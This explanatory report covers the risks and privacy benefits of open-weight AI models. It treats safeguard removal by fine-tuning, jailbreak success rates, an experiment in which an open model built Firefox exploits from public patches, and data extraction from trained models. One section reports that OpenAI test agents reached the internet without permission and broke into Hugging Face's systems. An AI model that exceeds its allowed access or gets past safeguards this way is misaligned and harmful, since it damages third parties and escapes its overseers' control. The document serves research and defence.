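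## How much danger open release adds

The strongest evidence that open release adds to existing risks concerns hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned Mozilla's security fixes into working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. There is much less evidence that criminals are doing this, and July's break-in at Hugging Face came from closed models.

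### Which safeguards survive publication

Monitoring, filters and bans depend on control over access to the model, as AISI explains, so they stop working once the weights are published. Safeguards built into the weights remain after publication, but some last much longer than others.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and banning users | Developer's servers | Lost, unless a hosting company does its own |
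| Filters on requests and answers | Developer's servers | Lost; users can switch off any filter that comes with the weights |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Developer's servers | Lost for every copy already downloaded |
| Trained refusals | Weights | Present at first, but fine-tuning removes them |
| Removing dangerous knowledge after training | Weights | Withstands a little hostile fine-tuning |
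| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Weights | Lasts best, but only for some subjects |

A developer can publish a filter alongside its model. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that builds a chatbot on open weights can use a filter like this to stop its customers from misusing the product, but criminals who run the model themselves will leave the filter off.

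Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The realistic aim is therefore to make this so laborious that few people manage it. But one person who succeeds can share the altered weights with everyone else. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

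### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the most promising way to build a lasting safeguard. Before training begins, the developer searches the text for dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, and removes it. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and developers struggle to remove it afterwards. If a model never learned something, an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model, which is harder than reviving knowledge it already has.

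In 2025, O'Brien and other researchers introduced a method for filtering training data that took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons.

However, research so far suggests that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or habits such as refusing harmful requests. Its success also seems to depend on details of the method. When OpenAI's researchers tried a version on gpt-oss, it had no useful effect. Outsiders can't easily work out why some attempts succeed and others fail, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

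Larger models may need stricter filtering of their training data, since they might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses. They might also piece dangerous knowledge together from harmless documents. A developer may discover either problem only at the end of an expensive training run, and may then have to start again. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that users put in the prompt.

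It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. Filtering therefore holds the most promise in biology and the least in hacking, where open models have advanced furthest.

### What GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 refuse

Leading open models refuse few dangerous requests, even before anyone modifies them. The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which could serve medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability, though the unfinished benchmark makes the hacking comparison with Opus less certain.

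CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed". They allowed the model to help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models CAISI had evaluated. CAISI and SaferAI asked different questions, so SaferAI's result doesn't mean GLM-5.2 never refuses.

Z.ai announced in August that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the delay doesn't seem to have strengthened the model's safeguards much. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, but Epoch's researchers,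 who don't sell a rival model, met no refusals in the Firefox experiment.

These comparisons mix the effects of openness and developer carelessness. Z.ai also offers GLM-5.3 through its own servers, where it could filter requests and ban users, and Epoch's attacks worked there too. A closed model from an equally lax developer would be about as easy to misuse at release. But after reading Epoch's report, its developer could tighten the filters for every user, while Z.ai can do that only for people who use its servers.

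### The Firefox experiment

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix appears in the published source code before the version containing it reaches users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. To avoid drawing attention to these fixes, Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements. But anyone who recognises one can work out what flaw it repairs and attack people who still have the old version. Exploiting the gap used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

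In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether a widely available open model could now do the work for an unsophisticated attacker. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and all the information public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that Mozilla had not yet shipped, then left it alone for up to 48 hours. The model had to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, without a further click. An attacker could use such a page to take saved passwords or the cookies that keep a user logged in.

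The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would also have to do some of that preparation, but could spread its cost over many attacks.

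All six attempts succeeded, but the attacks on the most recent versions all depended on the same additional unpublished flaw, which makes the result less impressive. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to break into Google's Chrome browser with GLM-5.3, and failed. Ament and colleagues don't find this failure very reassuring, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

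A working exploit is only one part of a crime. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker still has to set up the website and get Firefox users to visit it. But people already knew how to do that, and the model supplied the exploit, which used to require rare skill.

A closed model had already done something similar. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits from eight of them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported this on 8 June, less than five months before Epoch published its results. The two experiments can't show which model is better, because Anthropic counted successes per fix and Epoch counted them per version of Firefox.

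The results suggest software makers need to shorten the patch gap to less than a week. Firefox and Chrome release updates weekly. If a fix enters the public code just after one release, users wait about seven days for the next, and an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit can use it for the other five. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, move them from test versions to the main release faster, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they address.

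Keeping source code secret gives only limited protection. Mythos Preview also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Epoch has not tested whether open models can do this.

### Accidents and misuse with closed models

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how a closed model can cause harm while its developer has full control of the weights. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype on hacking tasks, and had switched off the filters it uses with customers so that it could measure everything the models could do. On 8 July the models, working as agents, began accessing the internet through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of answers to their tasks and found some of its users' login credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13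 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity behind the break-in on 19 July, six days after it ended, and told Hugging Face the next day.

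Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so this was an accident rather than misuse. A developer testing a model before publishing its weights could have the same accident. The incident also doesn't show that a closed developer's usual safeguards fail, because they weren't running. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

Jailbreaks are better evidence against those safeguards. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that unlock many kinds of forbidden request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic found that the Claude models it sells to the public can also build exploits when their safeguards are turned off. Attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards may therefore have a better tool than any open model, until the developer notices and stops them. Open release gives these attackers little and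 mainly helps those who can't find a jailbreak or who fear that the developer would catch them.

### Why private misuse leaves little trace

People have already used open image models to do serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Making these images does not require a model close to the frontier.

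For hacking, the public record is much weaker. Researchers have found open text models fine-tuned for malicious work, but that doesn't show how many people used them or what damage they did. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of capability at which people had predicted disaster. More than a month after Z.ai published its weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He thought such a release would have accelerated attacks but not caused a sudden leap in danger.

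A wave of announcements of critical software flaws followed, including PHP2Shell, which affected PHP, a programming language many websites use. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes ahead. The announcements don't settle the matter, because an announcement often means that a defender found the flaw first, and they don't show whether anyone used an open model.

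Attacks with open models are hard to count because no developer can see the attacker's prompts and report the abuse. Download figures don't help much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, but that figure doesn't show what people do with the model.

Victims usually can't tell which model was used in an attack. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the intruder's actions, but when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an open one. It found out because OpenAI investigated its own systems and came forward. If a criminal had run an open model on his own machines, Hugging Face might never have known. A tally of known incidents will therefore undercount attacks that used open models, perhaps by a lot.

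If people had used GLM-5.3 to shut down power grids or hundreds of hospitals, the damage would have been obvious even if they had run the model privately. The absence of such a disaster is real evidence against the most alarming predictions, at least for the first few months. It is much weaker evidence against a steady rise in ordinary crime. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to use fine-tuned open models to run long romance and investment scams with hardly any human involvement. These scams would be hard to distinguish from the many that people already run without AI.

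### What defenders can do in four to seven months

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders with early access to the best closed models. In July it estimated that these defenders had four to seven months.

Mozilla has shown how much a well-run organisation can do with early access. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published by Mozilla, attributes the increase to both better models and Mozilla's improved methods of directing them and sorting their results. Together, the organisations in Anthropic's early-access programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

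Yet GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox that autumn. Mozilla had used its head start well, but serious flaws remained after hundreds of repairs, and each new fix revealed another flaw to attackers. Mozilla's preparation probably made the attacks harder, since the model had to combine several steps, but it didn't prevent them.

Most organisations will prepare more slowly than Mozilla. A company often has to test an update before installing it, to make sure it won't crash other systems, and many updates require downtime. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that an AI system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A hospital without early access may not start preparing until the software's maker announces a fix, and by then attackers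 can start work too.

For some skills there may be no time to prepare. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. Z.ai had trained it on hacking tasks in controlled environments. CyberGym is only one benchmark, and GLM-5.3 still lagged by six to seven months on Epoch's broader set of hacking tests. But a government that plans around the average lag could be unprepared if a developer concentrates on one dangerous skill.

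Saxe wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. That makes sense for hacking, because attackers will soon have similar models anyway and defenders can use each month of delay well. But it is poor advice for biology, where seven months is too short to prepare a defence and safety depends much more on keeping dangerous knowledge out of open models.

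## How open models protect the people who use them

When people run an open model on their own machines, no company sees their prompts. That means a criminal leaves little trace, but the same privacy is one of the best reasons for a patient asking about a diagnosis or a lawyer summarising a client's file to use open weights. A closed service receives everything its users type, and they have to rely on the provider's promises about what happens to it.

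### The path of a prompt

When a woman pastes a letter from her doctor into ChatGPT and asks what it means, her device encrypts the text before sending it to OpenAI's servers. The servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it, so OpenAI has a readable copy, and it stores the conversation in her account. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep it for legal or security reasons. OpenAI may train future models on her chats, depending on her settings, but it doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

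People outside the AI company may also read users' conversations. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

If the woman runs an open model on her own computer instead, most of these exposures disappear:

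| Stage | Closed service | Open model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | The text leaves the user's device | The text stays on the device |
| Processing | The provider's servers handle readable text | The user's own chip does the work |
| Storage | The provider keeps a copy under its own rules | The user's software may keep a copy, which the user controls |
| Training | The provider may use the text, depending on settings and contract | No developer receives the text |
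| Human review | The provider's staff or contractors may read it | Only people with access to the machine can read it |
| Disclosure to a court | A court can order the provider to hand it over | A court has to order the user to hand it over |

The last column applies only when the model works alone. If she lets it search the web, her search terms go to a search engine, and the app that runs the model may send usage reports to its maker. But the model will still work if she disconnects the computer from the internet, which is a simpler privacy test than a closed provider can offer her.

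### The court orders on ChatGPT's records

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. In April 2025 a federal judicial panel combined the suit with about a dozen similar ones in one Manhattan court. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's records because the records might show how often the model repeats their articles to users.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to make OpenAI preserve all its chat records. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. Four months later OpenAI still hadn't said that it would, so on 13 May Wang (2025) ordered it to keep all the output records it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

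The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most customers of the API. It didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers whose contracts say OpenAI keeps none of their data. For everyone else, OpenAI could no longer keep its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days, even though almost none of them were involved in the lawsuit.

OpenAI's duty to keep new records ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang confirmed this in an order of 9 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. Chats already saved would stay accessible, and OpenAI had to keep retaining data from accounts the Times had flagged (Willison, 2025). Later in October, OpenAI said it was still storing some user data from April to September, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

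The newspapers also asked to read the chats. They first requested 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, according to a later court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of newspapers and other news companies suing OpenAI. OpenAI then proposed to search the chats itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported in November that Wang rejected this proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, left out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats.

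Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of records OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the lawyers could use the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the ruling on 5 January 2026. He considered the privacy interest weaker than in the wiretap case OpenAI had cited, because users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI.

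That reasoning matters to the privacy case for open models because someone who runs a model at home hasn't disclosed anything to a company. A court could still order her to hand over her own files, but she would know about the order and could contest it, whereas ChatGPT's users had to depend on OpenAI to argue for them.

OpenAI handed over the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, dating from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that these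 conversations were also anonymous, and that the parties would discuss privacy protections at a confidential conference.

The orders therefore covered more than 100 million conversations. In a brief filed in October, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 word-for-word copies in the sample of 20 million, or about one in every 830,000 chats. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the filing. If that is right, the newspapers received millions of private conversations for very few examples of copying, though Wang had held that the other chats could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence.

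The newspapers don't accept the sample as representative. In that filing, a July 2026 motion for sanctions, they accused OpenAI of deleting or replacing about 10 per cent of it, and of continuing to delete chats after Wang had told it to stop. Users who pressed "delete" had no way to tell whether OpenAI had broken a court order by deleting their chats, as the newspapers allege it did for some users, or had kept the chats against their wishes.

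By November 2026 the parties had asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is lawful. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported that Stein would soon take up the question. The harm to any one user has probably been small, since the lawyers are looking for news articles in anonymised text. But a long conversation about a rare illness and a job in a small town may identify someone even without her name.

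### The measures against DeepSeek's app

The DeepSeek case better illustrates what open weights add, because the company offered the same technology in two forms. People could use its chatbot, which sent their text to China, or download the weights.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. It asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot how they used personal data. They answered that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January 2025, the Garante found this answer "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered the companies to limit their processing of Italian users' data, and opened an investigation (Garante, 2025). The order took effect immediately (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*).

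Germany acted less directly. On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. Article 46(1) of the GDPR requires safeguards for personal data sent to countries such as China. Kamp said Chinese authorities have far-reaching access to data held by Chinese companies, and users have no effective legal remedies there, according to heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*.

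DeepSeek didn't comply, and it had no branch in the European Union that the commissioner could easily pursue. So on 27 June the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies then had to review the notice and decide whether to remove the apps, as The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores* explains.

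The legal scholar Theodore Christakis considers this an overreach. In an article summarised by the Cross-Border Data Forum, he argues that the claim of an illegal transfer is weak and that the Digital Services Act is the wrong tool for it. If other regulators copied the method, app stores would have to judge complicated privacy disputes, and an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.

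Neither measure applied to weights on people's own machines. The Garante limited what two companies could do with data they received, and the Berlin notice concerned apps that sent data to China. A student in Rome who runs DeepSeek's R1 on her own computer sends the company no data to process or transfer. An Italian business can run the same weights for its staff, though it must obey the GDPR when it handles their data. Whether the weights themselves contain personal data is a separate question.

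Open weights therefore let people use a model without trusting the company that made it. This matters a good deal when the best open models come from a country whose government many users distrust. The Garante noted that millions of people had downloaded the chatbot within days, but using the app did not give them this protection.

### Which models fit on which machines

Whether someone can run a model at home depends mostly on memory. The weights take up

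memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Moonshot AI lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. Data-centre cards commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory, and K3 would need 20 of them just to hold the model.

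K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but it needs enough memory for all of them. The model consists largely of 896 blocks called experts and uses 16 of them for each token. The next token may need a different 16, so the software has to keep all 896 in memory. Serving many users quickly takes more hardware, which is why Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators.

Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model with 31 billion weights, is about 90 times smaller. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 15.5 gigabytes of memory. Google's figure is 17.5 gigabytes, which includes an allowance for other things the software has to load. That fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card and leaves about 6 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, though a very long document could use that up. Google trains versions of the model to tolerate 4-bit compression and says they perform almost as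 well as the originals. The mobile version of the smallest Gemma 4 model needs just over 1 gigabyte, so it can run on a phone.

The privacy benefit is therefore spread very unevenly. A family doctor with a good desktop computer can summarise letters privately with a model perhaps a year behind the frontier. A bank, a ministry or a large hospital group can buy the hardware to run K3 and get both privacy and close to the best performance, but anyone else who wants K3 has to rent it.

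### Open models on rented servers

Most people who use open models probably do so on someone else's server. Nobody has counted the people who run them privately, but the rush to DeepSeek's chatbot suggests that people usually choose the more convenient option. All the open-model traffic on OpenRouter also passes through outside companies.

These users' prompts take much the same path as prompts to ChatGPT. The host receives readable text, may log it, and has to obey the courts of its own country. Users have to trust the host's privacy policy and security, and those who reach the host through a service like OpenRouter have to trust that company as well.

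Open models let users choose who hosts them. A German company can use DeepSeek's model through a German host without sending its text to China. If the host changes its terms, the company can move to another and keep the same model. But a user who picks the cheapest host without checking its terms may have less protection than OpenAI's ordinary customers do.

### Zero retention and confidential computing

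Closed providers' simplest answer to these worries is a zero-retention contract, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers. OpenAI offers this to business customers of its API. The arrangement withstood the preservation order of May 2025 because OpenAI had no stored chats to preserve from customers with these contracts.

A customer with a zero-retention contract still has to trust the provider, because outsiders can't see whether a server has saved a copy. In the copyright litigation, the newspapers say they learned what records OpenAI held, and how well it could search them, only after two years of disputes and a second round of questioning its witness under oath. An ordinary business customer would find out much less. The woman with the doctor's letter can't get a zero-retention contract for her ChatGPT account.

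Zero retention gives users more privacy, but it also makes misuse harder to detect, which weakens a safeguard that supporters of closed models value. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but a provider that keeps no records will struggle to notice someone who spreads a dangerous project over weeks of harmless-looking questions.

Confidential computing protects text while a server is working on it. The chip decrypts the data only inside a sealed environment that the server's owner can't look into. Before sending anything, the user's device requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the software that is running, and checks that it is the expected version. If everything works, the provider can't read the prompt and has nothing readable to give a court. Google's Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, runs its closed Gemini models this way.

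Here the user has to trust the company that made the chip and whoever checked the software, and assume that neither the chip nor the software has serious flaws. Researchers have broken several such systems, especially when they had physical access to the hardware. Still, this requires much less trust than relying on everyone at a provider who might have access to its logs.

The technique also works for open models, and it lets the user check more. The signed statement can include a digital fingerprint of the weights, which she can compare with that of the published file to confirm exactly which model is handling her text. With a closed model, she can confirm at most that the provider is running the same file as before.

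### Who looks after a model at home

Self-hosting removes the provider, so users have to handle security themselves. They have to encrypt their disks, install updates and keep strangers off the server. A thief who takes an unencrypted laptop gets every conversation saved on it. A clinic that connects its model to the internet without a password may expose more patient records than it would have under a contract with OpenAI.

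She also has to trust the software that runs the model and the site she downloaded it from. July's break-in showed that attackers can get into Hugging Face's systems. Anyone can also upload an altered copy of a popular model, and if she picks the wrong copy, she may install something harmful on the machine that holds her private files. Downloading from the developer's own page and checking the file's fingerprint reduces this risk, but many people won't take those steps.

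Large providers employ security teams that few clinics could match, but they also hold millions of people's conversations in one place, which makes them a far more attractive target for thieves and litigants than a clinic. For a clinic without technical staff, a zero-retention contract is probably safer than a badly maintained server. A journalist protecting a source faces more risk from a court order than from a burglary, and would do better with a small model on an encrypted laptop.

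## Personal data inside published weights

Running a model at home protects a user who pastes in her doctor's letter, but it doesn't protect people whose details were in the model's training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, by giving it a blank email header and letting it continue 5,000 times. Three such runs produced an average of 374 different email addresses per run that appear in the Enron emails, an archive of a bankrupt energy company's messages that was part of GPT-J's training data.

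### How a model memorises text

A language model can predict most text from general patterns, but no pattern predicts the last four digits of a stranger's phone number. The model can get better at predicting those digits only by storing them, which it does mainly when they appear many times in its training data. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) reports that text that appears only once is almost never recoverable. Someone whose address appears at the bottom of hundreds of forum posts is therefore more exposed than someone whose number appeared once in a club newsletter.

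In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed that GPT-2 would repeat personal details word for word when given the text that preceded them. A 2023 follow-up found that memorisation rises by roughly the same amount each time the model's size, or the number of copies of a passage in its training data, doubles. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) summarises both studies.

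Fine-tuning may not follow the same rule. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of copies of a personal detail poorly predicted whether a fine-tuned model memorised it. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters can't assume that the model won't memorise details mentioned only once.

### What a tester can measure with the weights

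The usual test takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first part, and checks whether it continues with the exact words that follow. A tester using a closed model usually sees only the replies, and may need thousands of attempts to catch a rare one. A tester with the weights can calculate the probability of the exact continuation without generating any text:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

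where each factor is the probability of the next correct token, given everything before it. Even if the model gives every correct token a 90 per cent chance, it will produce all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50).

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection used to train several of the models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, and at each position calculated how likely the model was, given 50 tokens, to produce the next 50 correctly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was above one in a thousand. As a check, they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

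Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised perhaps 0.6 per cent of passages across Books3, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It reproduced nearly the whole text of the Harry Potter book when given only the opening words. It had memorised less than 1 per cent of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. An author, or a person whose address is on the web, can therefore infer very little about their own case from a low average.

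Closed models memorise text too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers extracted thousands of words of the same Harry Potter novel, nearly verbatim, from each of four commercial models. The longest unbroken passage was 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 821 from GPT-4.1. But someone who holds a model's weights can try as often as their hardware allows, with no filter or log, so people whose details are extracted will probably never know.

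### Personal details recovered from open models

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested the Pythia models because their training data, the Pile, is public. They hand-checked 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet), then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6 per cent of these details exactly, including about 20 per cent of the email addresses but at most 5 per cent of the phone numbers. Even the smallest, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7 per cent.

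Nazare and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models in October 2026, prompting them with the 200 tokens that came before each item of personal data in web pages from the Pile. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B reproduced 329 of 4,695 email addresses, 548 of 9,005 Twitter handles and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers. Meta hasn't confirmed that it trained the model on these pages, but the results suggest it used at least some of them.

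The researchers then translated the preceding text into four languages. In Italian, the same model still produced 192 of the email addresses and 501 of the handles. A web search for a sample of the translations found no copies, so the model had probably never seen them. A developer that tests for leaks only in English will miss some of the ways to extract the same data.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent leaks are good guesses based on the prompt. If the preceding text gives a person's name and the company's website, a model can often work out the email address without having stored it. The study tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest completed about 1 per cent of email addresses and 0.2 per cent of phone numbers. In successful cases, the prompt already contained 85 to 90 per cent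 of the answer on average. Some prompts, for example, included a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When the prompt contained little of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero.

This is a good reason to distrust the headline rates, including the Enron result, since a model could build some of those addresses from common names and the company's usual format. But guessing probably doesn't explain everything. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English text without changing its meaning, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and handles. The rewording should have had much less effect on a model that was only combining names with company domains. Luo and colleagues' models also repeated far less than Pythia did, so they may have memorised less.

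Someone who knows only a person's name is unlikely to extract that person's email address or phone number from a model. Luo and colleagues used prompts built around names and recovered at most 0.06 per cent of email addresses and less than 0.01 per cent of phone numbers.

### Membership and inference

Privacy researchers also study whether someone can show that a particular record was in the training data, even without recovering its text. This is called membership inference. It matters when membership itself reveals something private, for example, if a clinic trained a model on letters about patients with HIV. The tests rely on the fact that models usually assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, and the results were close to random guessing. This is reassuring for models trained on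 huge amounts of web text, but membership could be easier to detect in a model fine-tuned many times on a few hundred patient records.

A model can also infer facts about a person that no training document contained. It might infer where someone grew up from their turns of phrase, or combine two harmless details into a revealing one. A wrong inference can harm the person just as much. Removing documents from the training data gives much less protection against inference, because there may be no document that states the fact.

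### Cleaning the data before training

Developers can remove personal details before training begins. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre did this for Apertus, a pair of open models they published in September 2025. They searched the text for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). They also removed pages from websites that had, by January 2025, opted out of crawling by AI companies, even if an earlier crawl had collected the pages legitimately. This cut the English text by about 8 per cent and the rest by 4 per cent.

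The markers don't cover names, phone numbers or street addresses. Automatic removal is hard because detectors raise many false alarms. Subramani and colleagues estimate that only about 278,000 of the nearly 1.3 million phone numbers their detector flagged in the Pile were real, even though it was much better than the earlier detector they compared it with. Deleting everything it flagged would destroy three or four other numbers for every real phone number removed. Apertus's developers left mathematics and code unmasked because false alarms are so common there.

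Developers can also remove duplicates, since repetition makes a model more likely to memorise text. Exact copies are easy to find, but pages that differ by a few words are harder to find. Developers also deliberately repeat their best documents in training to improve the model, and they lose some of that benefit if they stop.

Cleaning training data can also shift the risk to other people. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that removing some people's details could cause a model to memorise other people's. Adding details made the model memorise up to about 7.5 times as much of the personal information already in the training data. A developer therefore needs to test the model again after each change to the data.

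### Training a model not to recite

Apertus's developers also trained the model with a method called the Goldfish objective, which skips about 2 per cent of tokens when teaching the model to predict the next one. The preceding 50 tokens determine whether a token is skipped, so the same tokens are skipped in every exact copy of a passage. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess tends to make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

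To test this, the developers planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. On average, the finished models reproduced these no better than passages they had never seen. But the models reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages largely intact. All 22 were from famous works, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appeared elsewhere in the training data in slightly different versions. A single extra line break can move the gaps, so the model can learn words from one copy that fall in the gaps of another.

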